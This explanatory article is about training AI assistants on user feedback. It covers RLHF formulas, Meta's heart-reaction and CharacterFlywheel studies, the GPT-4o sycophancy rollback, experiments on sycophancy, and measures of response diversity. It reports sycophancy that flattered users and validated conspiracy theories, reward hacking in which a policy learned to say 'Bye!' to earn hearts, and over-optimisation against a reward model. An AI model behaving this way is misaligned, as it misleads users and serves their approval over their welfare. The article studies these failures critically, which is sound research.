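# Exploration and Diversity of Responses in AI Assistants Trained on User Feedback

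## How user feedback trains an assistant

An AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Meta's Meta AI, is a program that answers written requests in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time by assigning a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response. Researchers therefore describe an assistant as a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response given the user's prompt. The same prompt sent twice can get two different responses.

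Developers turn a language model into an assistant in stages. They first train it to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The resulting model continues text but does not yet answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a raw model that follows "What is the capital of France?" with more questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Developers then train the model on sample answers to teach it the question-and-answer form. After that, they adjust it according to what people think of its responses, mostly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to revealed preference theory in economics, which holds that one can learn what people want from how they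 behave. RLHF is appealing in practice because most people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one or define a good answer with a formula.

RLHF is now only one part of training. Developers also reward models for correct answers where a program can check them, as in mathematics. For requests where a program can't judge the reply, such as a message from someone who is grieving, the standard still comes from human judgment or from models that imitate it.

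*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some users want a reply that affirms their faith ("May the love and support of your faith bring you strength..."), while others want a secular one ("Remember that healing takes time..."). Suppose that 70% of the people who send this message prefer the secular reply and 30% the religious one. These percentages are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. Suppose also that each person's preference is firm and can't be inferred from the message.

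### The training loop

Training starts from a prompt, here the message about a loss. Developers sample several responses to it from the current policy. The responses that a person then sees side by side form the candidate set. The standard recipe goes back to OpenAI's InstructGPT model, introduced in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). For that paper, paid annotators ranked four to nine responses per prompt. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), paid annotators picked the best of four.

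Training generates far more responses than people could judge, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict their judgments. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, the reward, for a prompt and a response. Lambert reports that comparisons on about 33,000 prompts were enough to build the reward model for InstructGPT.

The assistant next writes responses to a further set of prompts. The reward model scores them in place of people, and an optimisation algorithm changes the assistant's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. Direct preference optimisation, a popular variant, solves the same problem directly from the comparisons, without a separate reward model. In the standard set-up, an episode consists of one prompt and one response, and the reward applies to the response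 as a whole. The reward does not account for what the user writes next, or how they are doing a week later, unless somebody builds that into the signal.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the tests a new ChatGPT model goes through before release: automated evaluations, hands-on sessions with experienced staff, safety checks, and finally a small A/B test. The A/B test randomly assigns users to one of two versions and compares measured outcomes, including thumbs up and down, choices between two answers, and patterns of use. If the new version does well, OpenAI releases it to everyone and can use their reactions in the next round of training.

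Developers can use user feedback both to train a model and to decide whether to release it. A fault that users reward may go undetected at both stages. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days of release, although the A/B test results had looked good.

### Annotators and users

In early versions of this loop, the feedback came from annotators rather than users. Labs hire these workers, often through a specialist vendor, to judge responses according to written guidelines. This process is slow and expensive. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as a small one, with data arriving in weekly batches over six weeks. Annotators are also not a cross-section of the public. According to Casper and colleagues, OpenAI reported that roughly half of its evaluators were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals and roughly half were between 25 and 34, and the company selected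 evaluators partly for their agreement with its own researchers. An annotator who compares two replies to the message about a loss is usually not the person who suffered the loss.

Unlike annotators, end users come with their own purposes, have read no guidelines, and have some idea whether the answer was useful to them. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a report from Meta, argues for training on user feedback directly because annotators may not share the priorities of the people who use the product. However, most users never click to give feedback, a click carries little information, and some people click in bad faith. Casper and colleagues also worry that cost will push companies towards free data from users even where it is biased or deliberately poisoned.

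A user feedback signal is anything a user does that a company records as a sign of approval or disapproval. Some signals are deliberate, such as pressing thumbs-up or thumbs-down, attaching an emoji to a response, or picking one of two answers shown side by side. Others are by-products of ordinary use, such as whether the user continues the conversation, whether their next message sounds pleased or annoyed, and whether they return the next day. These by-products overlap with engagement, which is how much and how often people use a product.

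Only the side-by-side choice compares two responses to the same prompt. A thumbs-up on the secular reply does not show whether the same user would have preferred the religious one. Lambert points out that some applications train future models on feedback, while others use it only to compare models, so a click does not necessarily teach the assistant anything.

Han and colleagues at Meta trained versions of an assistant using the heart emoji that users of Meta AI can attach to a response, which they call a Love Reaction. Only about 0.1% of responses receive one, but the researchers chose it because it was plentiful enough in absolute numbers, plainly positive, and correlated with whether new users were still active in their second week. They assembled a million examples from production traffic, raising the share with hearts to 10% to provide more positive examples, and trained a reward model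 to estimate the probability of a heart. They then trained the assistant versions on that estimate together with separate scores for helpfulness and safety, and ran an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version. The version that gave hearts the most weight received 28% more of them than the baseline, a rise from about 1,000 to about 1,280 hearts per million responses.

Training on a user signal therefore produces more of that signal. Han and colleagues call such reactions "practical proxies" and do not claim to be optimising satisfaction itself. A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone optimises in place of the one that matters.

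### Two formulas

The usual way to turn choices into rewards is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two responses to it. The left-hand side is the probability that a person who sees both prefers $y_1$. The reward of a response is $r(x,y)$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $e$ is the constant 2.718..., is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. If the reward of $y_1$ is one point higher, the probability is about 73%, and if it is two points higher, about 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding ten points to the reward of every response doesn't change it. To train the reward model, developers adjust it to maximize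 the probability it assigns to the choices people made.

In the grief example, 70% of choices go to the secular reply. To fit this, its reward must be higher than the other reply's by the natural logarithm of 0.7/0.3, or about 0.85.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the Bradley-Terry formula from a model of a single decision-maker who perceives the reward of each option plus a random error and picks whichever looks larger at that moment. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the formula follows exactly. This derivation treats the 30% as noise around one shared scale of quality. In the example, they are people who would choose the religious reply every time, but the pooled votes look the same in both cases.

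Users give a heart or a thumb to a single response, so the Bradley-Terry formula, which compares two, does not apply directly. Han and colleagues trained an ordinary yes-or-no classifier to predict hearts and used Bradley-Terry for the helpfulness scores, which came from annotators' comparisons.

The second formula is the goal that the policy update pursues:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

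The policy is $\pi$, and $\max_\pi$ means that training looks for the policy that makes the rest as large as possible. $\mathbb{E}_x$ is an average over prompts. The inner average, over responses $y$ drawn from the policy, is the expected reward. The policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a fixed reference, normally the assistant as it stood before this stage of training. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another:

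$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two policies agree. If the reference policy gave the secular and religious replies 50% each and the new policy always gives the secular one, the divergence is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The coefficient $\beta$ is the penalty per unit of divergence. The larger it is, the closer the assistant stays to the reference policy it started from, even when moving away would earn more reward.

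The penalty is needed because the reward model is only a prediction, and a policy that optimises it without restraint finds responses with undeserved high scores. The penalty keeps the policy close to the reference, but does not protect variety as such. In the exact solution, given by Zeng and colleagues, each response's probability is its reference probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. A response that the reference almost never gives therefore needs a very high reward to become common.

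### Exploration and diversity

An assistant explores when it produces a response that current estimates do not rank first, in order to learn how good that response is. It exploits when it produces the top-ranked response. Diversity is the variety in the responses that users receive, whether or not the developer learns anything from them.

Exploration and diversity can each occur without the other. A lab could explore thoroughly by sampling both replies to the message about a loss and showing the pair to thousands of annotators, establish the 70:30 split beyond doubt, and then release an assistant that gives everyone the secular reply. Another company could release an assistant that picks between the two replies at random, giving users variety, but learn nothing because it keeps no record of how they reacted.

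They do overlap in the candidate set. As Zhang and colleagues observe, if the model rarely produces the religious reply, few comparisons will include it, and more feedback of the same kind will not reveal that 30% of people wanted it. Developers can deliberately collect varied samples, or samples for which the reward model's predictions are uncertain; Casper and colleagues mention both. They can also keep collecting new samples as the policy changes and periodically retrain the reward model, as in the online variant of *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*.

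Who judges the replies also matters. A poor reply wastes a minute of an annotator's paid time, but it can hurt a user who has just lost someone. Any improvement that results from that user's feedback mostly benefits people who write in later.

This raises three questions. The first is whether feedback measures user welfare, meaning how well a person's life or task goes as a result of the response, regardless of what they clicked. The second is whether varying the replies helps, and if so, whether it helps the users who receive them or only the developer who learns from them. The third is who loses when users disagree, since an assistant that always gives the higher-scoring reply would leave 30 in every 100 of these users with the reply they did not want.

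## What user feedback measures and what it misses about user welfare

A thumbs-up records that a user approved of a response when they pressed the button. Whether the response benefited the user is a separate question, and the answer depends partly on what we mean by welfare. Three of the accounts philosophers have defended are useful for judging an assistant. On the first, welfare is how a person feels, so a response is good for a user if it leaves them less anxious or more cheerful. On the second, a response is good for a user if they would endorse it once they knew the relevant facts and had time to think. On the third, welfare depends on outcomes, so a response is good for a user if their task or their life goes better because of it, even if they never notice.

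A click can be misleading in any of these ways. Han and colleagues found, for example, that people often use the heart reaction to close a conversation on a warm note. A man might tell Meta AI that his day is going badly, receive a sympathetic reply that wishes him well, and attach a heart to it as a polite goodbye, even though he feels no better than before.

User ratings can miss whether people endorse a response on reflection. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. They describe a cluster of about 50 cases in which people sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached to a romantic interest, an ex-partner or a relative. Many regretted it immediately, and some wrote, "It wasn't me." These people had received what they asked for and would probably have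 rated the draft favourably when it first appeared.

Users can give a thumbs-up to a response that later causes them problems, because they notice nothing wrong when they rate it. For example, a shop owner asks for a spreadsheet formula to total her sales tax. It works on the rows she checks, so she presses thumbs-up. The formula leaves out refunds, and she only finds out when the tax office writes to her.

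The accounts can also disagree. In a second cluster of about 50 cases, Sharma and his co-authors found users who had adopted conspiracy theories that Claude had validated. Some ended relationships or lost money, yet most said they still believed the theories and expressed no regret. They may well have felt vindicated, and they appeared to endorse the conversation, but judged by outcomes they were worse off. They were also worse off on the reflection account, but only because it requires the person to know the relevant facts.

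In the example of the message about a loss, the accounts of welfare mostly agree. A mourner who prefers the secular reply will probably feel better for receiving it and endorse it later, and there is no fact unknown to the mourner that makes it the wrong reply. Feedback is most trustworthy in cases like this.

### Why clicks and welfare come apart

Users click the heart on only one in a thousand responses, and those who don't click include both users who were delighted and users who were harmed. The responses that get hearts are also not a random sample. Han and colleagues observed that hearts cluster in personal writing, recommendations and what they call "AI bonding". A heart also doesn't show how much the response mattered to the user.

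People judge a response almost as soon as they have read it, while the effects of advice about a career or a marriage arrive months later. This delay matters because people act on such advice. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of how personalised models affect people over time, cites work by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. They do not follow it blindly, since the study also cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted poorly justified moral advice.

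Users also see only the text of a response, not the source the assistant misread or the calculation it skipped. Someone who could easily check the answer often wouldn't have needed to ask. When Han and colleagues reviewed responses that had received hearts, these included factual answers that users "perceived as correct". The reward model they trained on hearts was poor at distinguishing factual responses from non-factual ones, as one would expect if the users who gave hearts often couldn't distinguish them either.

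Finally, people like agreement. This causes sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear even when it is inaccurate or against their interests.

More clicks would reduce random error, but they would not make users' judgements less hasty or better informed. If users reward agreement, a larger sample will only measure that tendency more precisely.

### Training on hearts

Han and colleagues chose the heart as their training signal after comparing it with thumbs-up and thumbs-down. They fitted a regression for each signal to see how well it predicted retention, which they measured as new users' activity in their second week. They controlled for factors such as how many prompts the user had sent on the first day. Hearts had the strongest association with retention.

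The heart is a proxy for retention, which is itself a proxy for satisfaction. People return to a product because it helps them, but also out of habit or loneliness. Perhaps people inclined to give hearts would have come back anyway. A regression on observed behaviour does not show which of these explanations is right.

The reward model predicted hearts very well. The researchers took ten earlier versions of the assistant, none of them trained directly for hearts, and computed each version's average reward score on responses to a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. They then compared these averages with the change in heart rate that each version had produced in a live A/B test. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. With only ten versions, a standard calculation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.80 to 0.99, but even the low end is a strong relationship. Han and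 his co-authors therefore propose using the score to block the release of any model that would lower the heart rate, together with separate checks for helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. The correlation provides no evidence about welfare because it only compares predicted hearts with actual hearts.

They then trained three versions of the assistant that differed only in the weight on the heart reward. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3.

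| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Safety scores also fell, by similar amounts in both versions trained on hearts. The helpfulness score comes from a reward model, so its 16% drop does not directly measure a decline in the help users received. The smaller gain in hearts, 9.7%, is also uncertain. The researchers calculate a 95% interval from just under 1% to about 19%, but they treat every prompt as independent. The test assigned users to versions, and one user may send many prompts, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The 28% rise is secure despite this problem.

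The last column of the table shows reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score through a feature that accompanies good responses without making them good. People tend to put a heart on the final message of a conversation they enjoyed. Final messages contain farewells, and messages with "bye" in them were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart in the training data. The reward model learned this association, so the policy learned to say goodbye, with closings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The most heavily trained version responded to gibberish with "Bye!" over and over.

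Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In one comparison, a user says their day is going badly. Both replies offer to listen, but the baseline ends by asking, "What's on your mind?", while the reply with the higher heart score ends with reassurance and a list of resources. Some users may prefer the list, but the rate of hearts cannot show whether the change served people who wanted to talk better or worse.

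Otherwise the main difference was tone. Responses became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. The largest gains in hearts came from role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Han and colleagues conclude that the heart model, used alone, would give too much weight to a narrow quality, mainly positive tone. They also found that it sometimes gave lower scores to justified refusals, since few people like being refused. Filtering the training data barely helped, so they relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

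### Optimising for engagement

A second report from Meta, *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), moves further away from individual reactions and treats engagement as the explicit goal. It describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Eight came after the public launch in July 2024, and the researchers tested each of these in a seven-day A/B test, typically with a tenth of the traffic on the new version and a tenth on the old one.

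They measured engagement breadth and engagement depth. Breadth is the share of days in the test week on which a user was active, averaged over users. Depth is the average amount of activity, such as messages sent, among users who were active at all. Depth can fall even when nobody writes less. If one user sends 10 messages and another sends 30, depth is 20. If a new version also attracts a third user, who sends two messages, depth falls to 14. A few very heavy users can also raise it.

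Version 14 had the largest rise in breadth, at 8.8%, and version 13 had the largest rise in depth, at 19.4%. Nie and colleagues count seven of the eight versions as improvements, although only six rose on both measures in their full results.

They discuss one exception, version 12, at length. Their main reward model was a preference model trained on annotators' judgements of which of two responses was more engaging. It scored version 12's responses above the previous version's on 70.7% of prompts from user traffic, a much higher win rate than usual, but on only 43.7% of prompts from internal testers. In the live test, breadth did not change and depth fell by 2.9%. The researchers' explanation is that training had pushed the policy towards responses that the reward model could not score reliably. They adopted a rule that the win rate should stay below 65%, and ideally near 60%. The evidence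 for that exact ceiling is weak, since version 14 had a win rate of 68.1% on user traffic and still produced the largest gain in breadth.

In Version 12, the policy over-optimised the annotators' judgements, not thumbs-up data. This failure still contributed to the decision about user signals, because it made the team more cautious about any reward that a policy could exploit.

The team trained models to predict several user signals: hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down, written feedback, and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. They found four biases that made such models unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning.

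Users often leave a clarifying question unrated and then press thumbs-up on the concrete answer that follows, so a model trained on thumbs gives long answers higher scores than clarifying questions. This fits the drop in follow-up questions in the experiment with hearts. It matters when users' preferences differ. For example, when someone writes about a loss, the best response may be to ask whether they would welcome a religious reply, and thumbs-up data would undervalue that question.

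Users also tend to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. A model trained on these clicks learns to score flattery highly, and Nie and colleagues link this to the sycophancy OpenAI encountered in ChatGPT.

Another bias came from differences between kinds of conversation. Romantic role-play and requests for images get very different ratios of thumbs-up to thumbs-down. A model can therefore predict ratings fairly well by recognising the kind of conversation, while learning little about what makes a response good within it.

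The remaining problem was that the models gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed in earlier turns. A user may reward a mediocre response because they were already happy, or withhold a thumbs-up from a good one because they were already annoyed.

The paper gives no figures for the size of these biases, but the team reporting them had a commercial reason to make user signals work. Nie and his co-authors kept only two of the signals, thumbs-up and continuation, and used them to help rank samples. The system generates several responses to a prompt, scores them, and keeps the best one as an example for further training. This limits the damage from a faulty signal, which can only affect the choice among responses that existing models produce. The paper describes the effective use of such signals in reinforcement learning as an open research question.

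Rewarding hearts taught the assistant to end conversations, while rewarding continuation favours responses that keep them going. Either may be right, depending on the user and the moment. A lonely user might benefit from another hour of conversation or from closing the app and calling a friend, and neither signal measures which would be better.

Nie and colleagues report no measure of user welfare, although their paper lists well-being among the characters' purposes. They track refusals, preachy tone, emoji, formatting, adherence to a character's instructions, and scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Some of these plainly affect the quality of the product, but none measures whether people were happier, less lonely or better informed after a week with the new version than after a week with the old one.

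### The GPT-4o rollback

The best-known failure involving user feedback is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released over 24 and 25 April 2025 and then withdrew. By OpenAI's account, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

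The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One was an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI also said that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. Other changes involved memory and more recent data, and OpenAI's account includes no comparison that isolates the effect of the thumbs data. The episode is therefore strong evidence that the release tests were inadequate, but weaker evidence that training on thumbs data caused the sycophancy.

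Automated evaluations and the A/B test had generally looked good. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and OpenAI had no release test designed to detect it. The company gave more weight to the favourable results than to the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test relied partly on the same kind of clicks that OpenAI had used to train the update. Such a test will favour a model that has become better at winning approval, whether or not users benefit.

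However, user feedback also helped reveal the problem, according to OpenAI, which monitored early use and internal signals after the release. The company promised to treat behavioural faults as grounds for blocking a release even when A/B results look good, add tests for sycophancy, and invite volunteers to try some models before release.

### Preferring the response that makes amends less likely

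Testing whether approval and welfare diverge requires an experiment that measures both. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how common sycophancy was and then ran three such experiments.

For that measurement, they gave 11 models a total of 11,587 prompts and counted how often the responses endorsed what the user had done or proposed to do. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The prompts included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The community had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all 2,000, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. In a case reported by The Decoder, a technology news site, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top-voted human answer explained that visitors are meant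 to take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable". These rates describe models available in 2025 and may not hold for later ones.

The experiments involved 2,405 participants in the United States, and the researchers registered their analysis plans in advance. In the first two experiments, each participant imagined being in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum and read either a response that endorsed their behaviour or one that agreed with the community's verdict against them. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight turns with either a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model. The sycophantic model endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models did.

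People who received the sycophantic responses rated themselves as more in the right, by about one to two points on a seven-point scale. They were also less willing to apologise, take the initiative or change their behaviour, by about half a point to one and a half points. The effects were smallest in the live conversations, where the sycophantic model reduced willingness to make amends by about 10%. In an exploratory analysis of letters participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of the non-sycophantic group apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of the sycophantic group.

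The same people rated the sycophantic responses 9% to 15% higher in quality. They reported more trust in the model and were about 13% more likely to say they would return to it with similar questions. If ratings like these were used as rewards, training would favour the responses that made people less willing to repair their relationships.

Two of the experiments tested whether the effect of a sycophantic response depended on its style (warm or neutral) or on whether participants were told it came from a human or an AI. Neither significantly changed how the response affected their judgements of the dispute, although participants trusted the advice more when told it came from a human. Telling users that an answer comes from an AI is therefore unlikely to protect them.

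The results have limits, some of which Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. The experiments compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral group, because participants tended to read neutral responses as mild endorsement. Part of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more contrite. Each participant saw only one kind of response, so "preferred" means that one group gave higher ratings than the other. The experiments mostly measured the intentions people reported right after a single exchange.

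The live conversations are also harder to interpret because the participants' own conflicts had no community verdict on who was in the wrong, as the Reddit disputes did. Some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. If someone has been treated badly, a disapproving model that makes them more willing to make amends may leave them worse off. The Reddit disputes therefore provide clearer evidence of harm, while the live conversations show that the effect extends to matters people care about.

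Observational data from real use point in the same direction. Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations that could disempower users by leading them to false beliefs, value judgements that are not their own, or actions that conflict with their values. Severe potential for disempowerment was rare. The most common type, severe potential for distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But among conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential received thumbs-up at above-average rates.

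This is a correlation, and it concerns potential harm, which an automated system rated from the transcript. People who leave feedback may also differ from those who don't. Sharma and his three co-authors suggest a more innocent explanation, that the ratings reflect a robust human desire to defer to someone else's judgement. However, the problem is not limited to raw clicks, because a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses sometimes preferred the response with greater potential to disempower when they tested it on artificial prompts. They note that human feedback still plays a central role in training assistants, even though developers now also use artificial data generated from written principles.

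### The case for trusting users

None of this shows that anyone else is a better judge of users' welfare. Annotators may not share users' priorities, which was the reason Han and colleagues gave for training on user feedback. An annotator can check whether a reply to a bereaved person is polite and safe, but the bereaved person knows better whether it consoled them.

Annotators also disagree a great deal. In an experiment by Nie and colleagues, three annotators judged how engaging the responses in each pair were. Reward models correctly predicted a randomly chosen annotator's judgement only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, the models were right about 71% to 73% of the time. Annotators may agree more about accuracy than about something as subjective as engagement. But it is not obvious that three strangers' judgements should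 outweigh a person's own reaction in deciding what that person will find worthwhile.

User feedback is probably more reliable for identifying bad answers than good ones. OpenAI observed that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A user who needs a train connection, for instance, will notice if the assistant made up the train. Approval is harder to interpret because users can mistake a pleasing but wrong answer for a good one. This suggests giving complaints more weight as evidence of failure than praise as evidence of success, though users can also complain about true answers they didn't want to hear.

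Disregarding what users choose is also open to the moral objection that it is paternalistic. If adults consistently prefer warm and supportive responses, a developer who trains the assistant to be sterner is substituting its own view of their good for theirs, however good its intentions. Sharma and colleagues give this objection some support. They hold that people must discover their values for themselves, and that an assistant which substitutes its own value judgements for the user's risks disempowering them. They also accept that adults sometimes choose to defer to others and that this need not be a problem. A woman who has decided to leave her husband may want encouragement rather than a fair hearing of his side, and she may know that this is what she is asking for.

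The objection is much weaker when people are mistaken about what they are getting. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the one experiment that tested for a link, sycophancy had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser more objective. Someone who asks "Was I wrong?" and mistakes flattery for an impartial verdict has not chosen to be flattered. An honest answer respects their choice to ask for a judgement better than the response they would have rated more highly.

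In many other cases, users do understand the choice. People who enjoy a cheerful tone, or who want a character in a story to adore them, aren't necessarily making a mistake, and a developer should have a good reason before overriding them. The same is true of the mourners who want a religious reply. They know what they are asking for, so a developer who gives them the secular reply because most people prefer it can't claim to be correcting a mistake.

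## What diversity of responses means and how it is measured

Whether an assistant's responses are diverse depends on which responses we compare and which differences we count. For example, an assistant that gives only secular replies to grieving people may still phrase its condolences differently each time, or suggest a walk to one person and a diary to another.

### Where responses vary, and in what

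A single answer can contain variety, such as ten different suggestions for a new café's name. Answers to the same prompt can also vary each time a user sends it, or from one user to another. They can vary between companies too, so a user who dislikes ChatGPT's answer can get a different one from Claude. One kind of variety does not guarantee another. If two companies' assistants each gave every user the same single café name, and the two names differed, the only variety would be between the companies.

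In any of these places, responses may differ in wording, ideas or values. "I'm so sorry" and "My condolences" express the same thought in different words. Advice to join a support group and advice to write a letter to the person who died are different ideas. The secular and religious replies differ in values because they rest on different assumptions about what can console a person, and rewording a reply doesn't help a mourner who rejects its assumption.

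Ten paraphrases of one idea are diverse only in wording. If a user with a broken ankle asks how to spend a free Saturday and all ten suggestions amount to a long walk, they are no more useful than a single suggestion to take one.

An answer that lists the same five ideas for everybody is harder to classify. It gives each user a choice, but it doesn't vary when the question is repeated or when different users ask it. If a thousand people opening cafés receive the same five names and most take the first, many cafés will share a name. The list is good enough for each owner but does little for anyone who wants the cafés to be distinctive.

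### Measuring variety

Most large studies start from embeddings. An embedding model is a neural network that converts a text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. One can picture each list as an arrow and compare the directions of two arrows by their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Here $a\cdot b$ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and $\|a\|$ and $\|b\|$ are the lengths of the arrows. Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0. For example, the arrows (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) score 0.8. Researchers sample many responses to a prompt, say 50, and average the similarity over all 1,225 pairs, with a high average meaning low diversity.

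Average similarity doesn't show how the responses are distributed. Fifty mild rewordings of one idea can have the same average as a collection in which one idea dominates and a few responses are quite different. Clustering gives more detail by grouping responses with similar embeddings and counting the groups, but the count depends on the algorithm and on how similar embeddings must be to belong to the same group.

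It is also possible to count ideas directly, if a person or another language model reads each response and labels its idea. A plain count treats an idea that occurs once in a thousand responses like one that occurs every other time. The effective number of ideas corrects for this:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

Shannon entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, measures how unpredictable the next idea is, where $p_i$ is the share of responses that express idea $i$. Suppose that eight of ten metaphors for time compare it to a river, one to a thief and one to a weaver. The entropy is $-(0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.1\ln 0.1 + 0.1\ln 0.1)$, or about 0.64, and $e^{0.64}$ is about 1.9. By this measure, the three ideas are slightly less varied than an even split between two, which would score 2. Two ideas in a slightly uneven split could also score 1.9, so the figure needs to be read together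 with the share of the most common idea.

None of these numbers measures whether people received the responses that suited them. If 70% of mourners want a secular reply and 30% want a religious one, and an assistant sends the replies in those proportions, the effective number of replies is 1.84 regardless of who gets which. Everyone gets the reply they want if the assistant matches replies to preferences, but only 58% do (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) if it assigns them at random.

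### The Artificial Hivemind

The best-known evidence that assistants lack variety comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers started with WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots, and kept short English prompts sent to GPT-4. They then used GPT-4o to separate the questions with one right answer from those with many. This produced 26,070 open-ended queries, of which 58% asked for creative writing and 15% for help with brainstorming. Three people judged each of 100 queries, and a majority considered 89 of them open-ended.

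For each of 100 queries in the main experiment, Jiang and colleagues sampled 50 responses per model from more than 70 models, 25 of which they report in detail. They sampled according to each model's own probabilities and excluded only the least likely tokens, so the responses could have varied widely. Yet in 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's responses to one query was above 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired responses to different queries. They call this repetition mode collapse, which means that a policy concentrates on a few responses although many others would be acceptable.

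Rephrasing the query increased diversity only slightly. In a further test with 42 models, responses to the same wording had an average similarity of 0.82, compared with 0.78 for responses to different wordings of the same request.

Different models also gave similar responses, with an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. OpenAI's GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 both began product descriptions for a phone case with "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced exactly the same motto for a self-help page, though this is less surprising because they come from the same company. Similarity between different companies' models matters more for users, because switching assistants may not get them a different idea.

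The researchers also tested whether automatic scores match human opinion when several answers are good. They collected 31,250 human judgements, with 25 people rating each response or comparing each pair. They compared the average human ratings with scores from six reward models, four language models acting as judges, and 56 language models scored on how predictable each response was to the model. All three kinds of score matched human ratings less closely when people rated the responses about equally, and when they disagreed with each other. If a reward model scores two equally popular replies differently, training will push the policy towards the higher-scoring one even though people like both equally.

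Part of this weaker agreement is statistical. When people rate responses about equally, the average ratings hardly vary, so even a good predictor can correlate only weakly with them. An average of 25 ratings is also less precise when annotators disagree. The drop shows that the models' scores are a poor guide for contested responses, but it doesn't measure exactly how much worse the models become on them.

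### Rivers, thieves and weavers

Jiang and colleagues illustrated their findings with a request for a metaphor about time. They pooled 50 responses from each of 25 models, plotted the embeddings in two dimensions, and reported just two clusters: a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which time is a weaver. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined this example and the wider argument.

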